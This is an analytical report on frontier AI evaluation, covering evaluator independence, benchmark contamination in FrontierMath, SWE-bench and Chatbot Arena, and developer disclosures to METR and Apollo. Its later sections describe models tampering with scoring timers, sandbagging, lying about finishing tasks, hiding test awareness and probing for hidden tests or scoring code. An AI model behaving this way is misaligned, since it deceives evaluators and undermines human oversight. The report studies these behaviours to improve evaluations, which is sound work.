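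In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department and says that the arrangement raised concerns about its independence. The arrangement does not show that anyone has altered a test result. Governments often coordinate agencies centrally, and a White House that is deciding whether to restrict a model has good reason to want the testers' findings quickly. But an informal reporting line leaves few records, so outsiders would struggle to find out if someone pressured the testers.

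One reply is to put the agency's duties in a statute, which would make them harder for a new administration to change. The statute could also require the agency to send its findings to both Congress and the White House. Statutes don't remove political pressure, though, and even the European Commission, with its legal powers, is a political body. Another option is to have both government and private evaluators. A private evaluator may worry about losing access, and a government one about displeasing a minister or president, but these pressures won't always push in the same direction. A disagreement between the two about a model is a useful warning, provided both are allowed to publish.

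### Fixing poor tests in law

Evaluation methods are changing faster than laws usually do. If a legislature had required a particular set of hacking tests in 2024, developers might still be paying for them now, long after their models had learned to pass. A company could also treat the required tests as sufficient and stop inviting other evaluators in. METR is also concerned that formal oversight would add friction while everyone is still learning.

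The existing laws mostly avoid this by not naming any tests. The EU Code calls for methods that reflect the state of the art, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach and then follow it. But a developer can choose an undemanding approach, and a regulator may struggle to prove that a test was out of date. Lasting rules about access and disclosure are easier to write, because in five years an evaluator will probably still need the final checkpoint, enough time and honest answers, whatever test it is running.

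Compulsory reviews can also burden small companies more than large ones, since much of the cost is the same for both. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The American framework reportedly leaves out many companies with less advanced models. But without published criteria, a growing company can't easily tell whether its next model will be advanced enough to need a review.

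## Does showing the test to the developer spoil the score?

Showing the test to the developer doesn't always spoil the score, because a company can hold a copy for years and never train on it. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has trained on the test, and the most common check, which compares results on shown and hidden items, can miss a large leak.

### Four ways a secret test can leak

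The most direct leak is training on the test items themselves, which can happen by accident. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real open-source software, is close to the worst case because its tasks and solutions were public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models to find out what they had memorized of the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all recalled some of them. In one case, given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced the original programmer's fix, including the line numbers.

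A developer can also train its model on items similar to those in the test. If it sees that a benchmark contains a lot of number theory, it can pay mathematicians for more number theory problems, or have a model rewrite the disclosed ones. Any real improvement would be in number theory, but people would read the higher score as progress in mathematics generally.

Scores can leak information even when the items stay secret. A developer that submits 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score has used the test to choose its model, and part of that version's lead is probably luck.

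Finally, the developer may log the questions when the test runs on its computers. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and withholds some of the problems from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that its software kept timing out on GPT-5.2 Pro, so staff ran the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. This sent the held-out problems through OpenAI's servers too. Developers can agree to keep no record of such prompts (zero data retention).

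A developer that promises not to train on the test is still free to write similar items, compare model versions by score and keep logs. This was one of the complaints in the dispute over FrontierMath.

### The FrontierMath dispute

More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch announced in November 2024. The problems were mostly unpublished, so a model could not simply have memorised them from the internet. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%. No earlier model had scored more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's support for the benchmark became public the same day, in a footnote to an updated version of Epoch's paper.

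The footnote didn't say what OpenAI had received in return. That came out in January 2025, after complaints on the web forum LessWrong. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see them and their solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore run the benchmark in-house as often as it liked.

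The held-out set was to contain 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too and receive the questions, but not the solutions. Epoch was still finalising the set in January, so nobody could have used it to check o3's score in December. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote as though a separate set that OpenAI had not seen already existed, but its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing the set and couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on it. Glazer also said he believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately.

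OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Some LessWrong readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted this would help much, since nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept its promise and developers often don't notice what they are training on. Others worried that OpenAI could use the problems to compare training methods without training on them. As quoted in the online debate, OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

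The mathematicians who contributed the problems had signed NDAs covering them, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or write them up in common online editors. Many did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work or would receive a copy. Epoch's agreement let it tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some of them and didn't name the company. It needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the partnership publicly, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Besiroglu later said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians. They had a good complaint even if OpenAI never misused the problems, because some of them might have declined the work had they known.

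When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, Epoch ran its own test and got a lower score than OpenAI had announced the previous December. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound, from a version with more computing power. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's harness may also have been better and that the two may have used different sets of problems, one of 180 and the other of 290. The gap is weak evidence about whether OpenAI trained on the test, because OpenAI could see most of the problems in Epoch's set, and training on them would have made Epoch's score too high as well.

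Later results are more useful because Epoch has split them by what OpenAI could see. Tiers 1–3 are the main set, and Tier 4 is a smaller set of research-level problems. The figures for GPT-5 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and those for GPT-5.4 Pro come from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Problem set | Solved, OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, held out |
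|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen, which is the opposite of what a leak should produce. Epoch AI described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but that gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). Epoch considers neither this gap nor GPT-5.4 Pro's gap on Tier 4 statistically significant.

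These results make large-scale training on the answers look unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller leak. If the two groups of Tier 4 problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by luck only about 3% of the time. So the held-out problems may well be easier for AI models. If so, a modest leak could have raised the scores on the shown problems without closing the gap. The three Tier 4 rows cover the same 48 problems, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence. A better check would be to see how models from Anthropic and Google do on both groups. If they also do much better on the held-out problems, difficulty probably explains the gap. If only OpenAI's models had an unusual advantage on the shown problems, that would be more worrying.

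### How large a gap is suspicious?

Suppose a benchmark has 250 shown and 50 hidden problems, as FrontierMath was supposed to have. A model solves a fraction *s* of the shown problems and *h* of the hidden ones. If the evaluator chose the hidden problems at random, the standard error of the gap is roughly

√[ *s*(1 − *s*)/250 + *h*(1 − *h*)/50 ].

For a model that solves 25% of the shown problems and 10% of the hidden ones, this gives a standard error of √(0.00075 + 0.0018), or about 5 percentage points. The 15-point gap is three times as large, so luck is a poor explanation. For a model that solves 15% and 10%, the gap is about one standard error, so an honest developer would often get a result like that by luck.

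Even the larger gap is a little less conclusive than it looks, because 10% of 50 is only five correct answers and the formula is imprecise with numbers that small. A common alternative formula, which pools the two groups on the assumption that their true success rates are equal, gives a gap of 2.3 standard errors instead of three.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small hidden set, so adding shown problems would barely reduce it. Increasing the hidden set from 50 problems to 200 would make the five-point gap about 1.6 standard errors instead of about 1, and even 500 would leave it slightly below two. A set of 50 hidden problems can therefore expose blatant cheating, but it can't show whether a developer gained five points.

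### Leaks that raise both scores

The calculation also assumes that training on the shown problems doesn't help with the hidden ones. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They studied "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose essentially the same task as a test item in different words. Work from 2023 and 2024 had already found such duplicates in training data and linked them to higher scores on the duplicated items. The 2026 study tested whether the duplicates also help with the rest of the benchmark.

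The researchers used three benchmarks, MuSR (reasoning problems), MBPP (short Python programming tasks) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). They split each in half and trained Olmo 3, a small model whose training data is public, on exact and rewritten copies of one half. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves.

| Benchmark and type of copy | Score before | Copied half, after | Other half, after |
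|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, rewritten (most varied version) | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, rewritten | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

An evaluator who compared scores on the two halves of MuSR would have found almost no gap and cleared the developer, although both scores had risen by more than 20 points. On MBPP, the same check would have detected training on exact copies, but probably not on rewritten ones. The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because Olmo's original training data already contained about half of that test set word for word, a mistake its developers have since fixed.

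Some of these gains might be real ability. To check, the researchers also tested the model on a related benchmark in each case. Training on rewritten MBPP tasks raised the model's score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, so it may have become better at programming in general. After training on MuSR copies, its score on a similar set of detective puzzles didn't change. This is only weak evidence that the gain was narrow, because the model was already scoring close to chance on those puzzles, which may have been too hard for it.

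The researchers then tested whether a more realistic share of rewritten copies had the same effect. They estimated that natural copies of each MBPP item make up about 4 in 10,000 training examples, and mixed copies of MuSR items into ordinary training data at that rate. Olmo and two models from the Chinese developer Qwen scored 10 to 11 points higher on the uncopied half than they did when trained on clean data. For Olmo, part of this difference arose because the cleanly trained model got worse. The total share of copies was also larger than the per-item rate suggests, since 125 items were copied at once and together made up 5% of the training mix. The researchers had found no natural copies of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows what could happen to a benchmark as widely imitated as MBPP, but doesn't estimate how inflated published MuSR scores are.

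FrontierMath is probably less vulnerable to this. Its problems come from dozens of authors and most branches of mathematics, so practice on one should help less with the next. But nobody outside OpenAI can run the equivalent experiment, because it requires access to the problems.

Developers filter their training data, but the usual filters look for matching strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several of these filters, including those Anthropic and OpenAI had described for earlier models. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates of CodeForces programming competition problems. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

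These filters also raise a problem for secret tests. The developer of K2-Horizon, an open-source family of models, searched its training data for runs of eight tokens that also occurred in any of 208 benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that matches were rare and that the search would miss paraphrases and translations. The developer could only run this search because it had the benchmark questions. If a secret question leaks onto a website, a developer that has never seen the test can't filter it out and may train on it without knowing.

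### When the developer sees only the scores

Suppose an evaluator keeps its 50 questions secret and tells the developer only the total score. The developer submits ten versions of its model, all of which would solve 50% of such questions in the long run. On any one set of 50 questions, a version's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7.1 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, which here is about 11 points. The best version should therefore score around 61%, but on 50 new questions it would score about 50%.

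Using 500 questions would reduce the expected excess to about 3.4 points, and comparing two versions instead of ten on the original test would reduce it to about 4. The excess is also smaller because real versions of a model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, ten versions would gain about 8 points instead of 11. Nobody in this example has cheated, since choosing the version that does best is a normal part of building a model. The score is inflated only because the developer used the same test to choose the model and to advertise it.

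The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI system *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and a probability π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*) of beating system *j*. The calculation assumes that the published results are a fair sample, which they aren't if a company can discard its bad ones.

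*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 over three months. A company could try many variants and release the one that scored best, and the site published nothing about the others. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study because they were unhappy with how the site had treated Cohere's models.

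How much a company gains this way is disputed, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures. In one passage, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, while in another the gain is 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new users vote.

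The researchers also tried it on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that these scores were within the margin of error. But a company that can publish 1069 and discard 1052 gains an advantage from that error over a company that submits only one model.

LMArena's figure is probably the better guide to the luck involved, since the simulation depends so heavily on its assumptions. But luck isn't all a company can gain from repeated testing. When two versions really differ, testing also helps the company find the one that Arena voters prefer, which may not be better at anything else. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable as long as readers don't take an Arena score as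 a measure of general ability.

LMArena first defended itself by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this didn't address the complaint, since the company can look at the scores before deciding which model to release. LMArena has since said that if a company tested more than 10 variants at once, it will mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. This should remove most of the luck from the scores.

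Companies can still learn what Arena users ask, because a developer that runs its own model can record every prompt the site sends it. Testing more variants brings in more prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was slightly lower. LMArena objects that an AI judge, not human voters, decided these comparisons. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many points a company would gain on the live site, but it is good evidence that training on a test's prompts can raise the test score without making the model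 more knowledgeable.

### What secrecy hides

The case for hidden tests is weaker if the questions are faulty. When Epoch launched FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%. On June 12, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

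People argued for a year and a half about whether OpenAI's access had distorted scores on a test in which two in five problems were faulty. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) notes that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, but the rankings stayed broadly the same. If so, the errors skewed estimates of the models' abilities more than comparisons between them.

Openness might have caught the errors sooner, but publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post from 2025, points out that the first of FrontierMath's public sample problems contained a formula that made no sense. The problem had been online for four months, and apparently nobody had told Epoch about the mistake, which took five minutes to spot. The problem's author admitted the mistake but thought models had inferred his meaning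 from context.

Open items helped more with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found that 59.4% were flawed, often because the tests rejected correct solutions. Partly for that reason, and partly because of the contamination, it recommended that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and software engineers judged about 30% of them broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

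By that time the best models were passing 80% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix was enough. In others, the models may have guessed or remembered requirements that the instructions left out. Outsiders could work this out only because OpenAI could examine the instructions, tests and reference solutions. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists another 858 held-out tasks and 276 from private companies, which might contain just as many errors, but outsiders can't check them in the same way.

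Outsiders can't reproduce hidden tests either. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath problems with a programming tool, while Epoch's own run gave 11%. Glazer attributed the higher score to much longer reasoning than ordinary users could get, but other researchers couldn't rerun the test or look at the problems to judge what either number meant. Glazer wrote in response to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that he wasn't sure keeping the benchmark private was worth the effort of explaining the results.

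An evaluator can keep a test from developers and still have independent reviewers check it under an NDA. In FrontierMath's early days, by contrast, the developer with the most to gain from the answers had most of them, and Epoch needed that developer's permission to show them to anyone else.

### Which remedies work?

| Remedy | What it helps with | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Small held-out set | Catches blatant training on the shown items | Large random error; misses gains that spread to hidden items |
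| Fresh items for each test | Prevents memorisation and makes earlier scores less useful | Costly to write; difficulty can vary between batches |
| Delayed release | Lets outsiders check the items after the test | Each batch works only once |
| Unsolved problems | There is no known answer to leak | Measures only the very top of a model's ability |
| Written no-training terms | Discourages deliberate misuse | Hard to verify; may not cover similar items or logs |

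A held-out set takes little effort to keep and is worth having, but it should be a random sample and contain many more than 50 problems if the evaluator wants to detect small leaks. The evaluator should also hide it completely, including the questions. In Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, OpenAI has the questions for the held-out problems but not the solutions. A company with good mathematicians, or by now a good model, could work out many of the solutions itself.

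Fresh items avoid most of these difficulties. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own research, and gave AI systems a short deadline to solve them. Harvey (2026) reported OpenAI's result in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. Nobody could have trained on the problems, but a test of ten problems is very small. Five successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 76%.

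Using new questions doesn't remove the need to disclose funding. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that foundations and AI companies paid for a later round of research-level problems. The companies gave unrestricted donations, and Anthropic, one of the donors, didn't submit a model. This arrangement is better than having a single developer own the questions.

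Glazer has suggested publishing test problems after a delay. Evaluators would collect perhaps 30 new problems a month, test every model on them at once and then publish them. Mathematicians could then find mistakes in the problems, and readers could see what the models had solved. Over a year this would produce about as many problems as FrontierMath has now. Evaluators would have to keep paying for new problems, and a model's score might rise one month only because the problems were easier. But for ordinary tests of ability, which do no harm once public, this seems the best compromise between secrecy and error-checking.

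Epoch AI has also tried problems that nobody has solved. On its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, it offers programs that check proposed solutions, for a fee, and promises not to give any company exclusive access. A related benchmark uses unsolved questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, 17 of which people and AI systems have since solved. Epoch AI noted in October 2026 that every model it had tested had a knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data ends) earlier than any of those solutions. This method is very good at excluding memorised answers if the problems really are unsolved, but that can be difficult to establish. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had never heard of.

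A written promise is better than a verbal one, if only because an employee who sees a breach can cite it. It should prohibit more than training on the test items. It could also bar the developer from using them to write similar items or choose between model versions, and require it to delete its logs. For score feedback, Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time, and publication of every score. An evaluator could at least report how many versions a developer had tried. Readers could then judge how much of a narrow lead might be luck, and the developer would reveal very little.

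Contracts bind only the developer, not its models, and capable agents now search for hidden tests themselves, as GPT-5.6 Sol did during METR's evaluation. Investigators also concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. Evaluators therefore have to keep answers and scoring code off any machine the model can reach, even if the developer has never seen them.

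## Does what the developer tells the evaluator change the result?

What the developer discloses usually changes how much the evaluator trusts its score, and only occasionally changes the score itself. In the tests published in 2025 and 2026, the largest changes in scores came from the evaluators' own decisions, especially about how to count cheating. Developers' disclosures had more influence on the conclusions evaluators drew from those scores. Most of the evidence comes from METR's tests of OpenAI's models, because METR often publishes what it received and when.

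### What a time horizon is

METR's main measure is the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

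*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the chance is 50%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 30 minutes. Those two points imply that β is about 0.8 and that the model would succeed on roughly 30% of tasks that take a person eight hours.

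The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of all two-hour jobs, because the tasks are tidier than most real work and the people METR timed had little background on them, like a new contractor. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest.

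METR has few very long tasks. In May 2026 it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

### More time and more information

METR ran a small test of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint and ran quick experiments in a harness optimised for a different model, o1. It estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. OpenAI shared some of its internal results and helped METR interpret them. GPT-4.5 fell between GPT-4o and o1 in both sets of results, which made METR more confident in its own.

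This was a sensible way to check for a broken set-up, but it couldn't rule out that METR and OpenAI had both failed to draw out the model's best performance, and METR's harness gave some reason to worry about that.

METR had longer with o3 that April, 15 days by OpenAI's count or three weeks by METR's. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that METR again tested earlier checkpoints and saw a subset of the internal results. METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half, and caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. In one task, o3 was supposed to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by making the timer record a tiny running time.

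METR noticed no signs of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but a model could underperform on purpose without its outputs showing it. METR thought reliable detection would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning.

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before the model's August release and spent three weeks on the evaluation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits two disclosures from OpenAI with improving the test. The first was GPT-5's reasoning. An AI system read it, which helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating. The second was OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that neither the measured abilities nor the monitoring results were misleading.

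METR could therefore reach a conclusion about sandbagging in its GPT-5 test that it could not reach in its o3 test. Some of the improvement clearly came from disclosure, since METR couldn't have searched reasoning it had never seen. It is hard to say how much, because METR's methods had also improved and it was testing a different model.

Later tests weren't always longer. miclchen reports that in early 2026 UK AISI had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research got its first checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26, for a launch on February 5. Apollo declined to assess the model formally, according to *Scheming research*, its list of past assessments. One reason, according to the forum post *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, was that the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo expected to need a lot of time to develop suitable experiments. This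 is the clearest case of a lack of time changing the outcome, though the change was that Apollo produced no formal assessment.

Even a routine time-horizon test takes METR at least one or two weeks. METR launches about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day, but the software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspected cheating. With a week's access, METR has little time to repeat anything that goes wrong.

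OpenAI gave METR a second checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 7, 2025, and confirmed on November 11 that it was the final one. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. The published report uses only results collected after the warning, except where noted.

This disclosure changed the data behind the score, but METR gives no earlier estimate to show how much difference it made. METR might not have found the bug on its own, because a faulty model can look just like a weak one from the outside. The warning came late, leaving METR about two days to redo its work before sharing a draft.

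### The assurances in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report

METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could soon pose either of two dangers: making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or "rogue replication", in which an AI system gets the resources it needs to run independently and avoids being shut down. METR measured the new model's horizon, projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead, and asked whether a model with the projected horizon could do either.

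The argument depended on facts that METR couldn't measure, so METR sent OpenAI a list of questions on November 5. OpenAI answered the most critical parts five days later. METR published a summary of the answers next to the assumptions they supported, and the first two columns below are based on both. The third column is an inference from how METR's argument works.

| What OpenAI told METR | What it supports | If it were false |
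|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities or directly train the model to hide misaligned reasoning. | Training did not make the test misleading. | The horizon could be much too low, and innocent-looking reasoning would prove little. |
| The measured abilities fit the trend in training compute. OpenAI has no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume. | The model is not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering. | METR's monitoring might miss deception, since METR developed it on earlier models. |
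| OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's core results. It has shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. | METR's results are consistent with what OpenAI's researchers know. | METR might have tested a much weaker system than the one OpenAI can run. |
| OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight. | The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security. | Even a model with a short horizon could do damage inside the company. |
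| OpenAI shared confidential information about the assumptions in METR's forecast. | METR's upper limit of 20 hours is reasonable. | Dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than METR expected. |

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying any of them. The statements didn't change the estimated horizon, but METR's conclusion that the risk was low depends on them.

METR had some evidence of its own on sandbagging, though it described this evidence as weak. It examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, using an AI monitor for some and human readers for others. The monitor flagged seven, but people checked them and found that all were false alarms. In an earlier trial, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it would probably have detected frequent sandbagging but could have missed rare cases.

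METR had to take OpenAI's assurance about internal use on trust. An evaluator that uses a model through an API can't see what work the model does inside the company or who supervises it.

The wording of the answers also limits what they establish. "No known evidence" covers only what OpenAI's staff had noticed, and an answer about techniques that "drastically" improve performance doesn't cover those that improve it moderately. OpenAI could have answered honestly and still been wrong. In METR's summary, the assurance about monitoring refers to GPT-5's reasoning rather than that of the model under test. That may be a slip, but an evaluator should clear it up before relying on the answer.

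A moderate improvement that METR overlooked could have mattered. METR's worst-case projection was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. If METR had missed a technique that lengthened horizons by half, the projection would have reached 20 hours, the top of the range METR considered plausible. METR thought even 20 hours was too short for either danger, so its conclusion had some margin for error. But that margin depended on METR's judgement of what a dangerous model would need, which is hard to test.

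OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and METR's usual method gave it a horizon of about 6 hours. This was well within the forecast, although the comparison is loose because METR had changed its set of tasks by then. The match also doesn't show that OpenAI's confidential information was accurate, since a forecast can come true even if some of its assumptions are wrong.

Unverified assurances are still useful. When METR publishes them, OpenAI's employees can see what the company claimed, and an employee who knows that a specific claim is false can dispute it. A vague statement that the company had "cooperated fully" would be much harder to prove false.

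### When incidents are good news

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had told it about GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour inside the company. If OpenAI's monitoring had caught fairly obvious misbehaviour, and OpenAI had been willing to report it, METR thought the company would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also credited OpenAI with avoiding training against the model's chain of thought. Such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

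Disclosure made a difference here, because METR couldn't have drawn that conclusion from its own tests. But the inference could be wrong, because a company that catches its model's clumsy deceptions may still miss the skilful ones. METR acknowledged this, writing that if future models misbehaved much less, it might become more concerned, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

METR would then have to decide whether a short list of incidents meant the model was safer or just better at hiding its misbehavior. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment test can't settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

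METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports depend even more on disclosure. METR notes that one review relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Without that evidence, METR could have commented on Anthropic's reasoning but would have had little basis for judging whether the facts supported it.

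### What the reasoning traces added

Apollo Research's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 comes closest to isolating the effect of a single disclosure. In one task the model had an incentive to score below 50%, but it scored 99.6%, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that didn't sandbag on any task of this kind.

The signs of suspicion that Apollo found in the reasoning for 52% of the samples come from this task. In some samples, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". The signs disappeared when Apollo removed the incentive to sandbag, so the model was presumably reacting to the incentive rather than to the questions.

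The reasoning did not change the score of 99.6%, but it made the score less convincing. A model may answer honestly because it realises it is being tested for sandbagging, but behave differently when it thinks the threat is real.

The scores are somewhat reassuring on this point. In the other 48% of samples, Apollo found no comparable sign of suspicion. If every sample counted equally, GPT-5.5 must have answered at least 99% of those correctly too, because there were too few wrong answers overall for a lower rate. So it apparently didn't need to mention a test to behave well, though it may still have recognised the test without mentioning it.

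Apollo raised this possibility itself when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which mentioned less often that it was being tested. Forkast, a trade news site, quotes Apollo as cautioning that the model might be less aware of tests, or that its awareness might be "less visible to evaluators". Forkast concludes that Sol has learned not to reveal its awareness, noting that at the same level of reasoning effort, Sol thought more often than its predecessor about how it would be graded. That fits the second explanation, but Apollo's statement leaves both open.

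Even complete reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that after a lot of reinforcement learning (training by reward), one of its models could reason so elaborately about its situation that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being evaluated. METR also found odd language in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, such as a worry about "code illusions" in a solution that might be invalid. If reasoning keeps getting harder to read, evaluators will learn less from the same disclosure.

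Evaluators can detect some misbehaviour without reading a model's reasoning. When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning but without zero data retention, so OpenAI could keep a record of what METR sent. METR normally requires zero data retention for its private tasks when it uses outside providers of open models. It read the model's reasoning on only 31 runs from its AI research tasks and said it hoped to cover all its main tests in future. METR doesn't attribute the small sample to OpenAI's ability to keep records, but an evaluator in this position may have to choose between reading a model's reasoning and keeping its tests private.

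### Harnesses and token budgets

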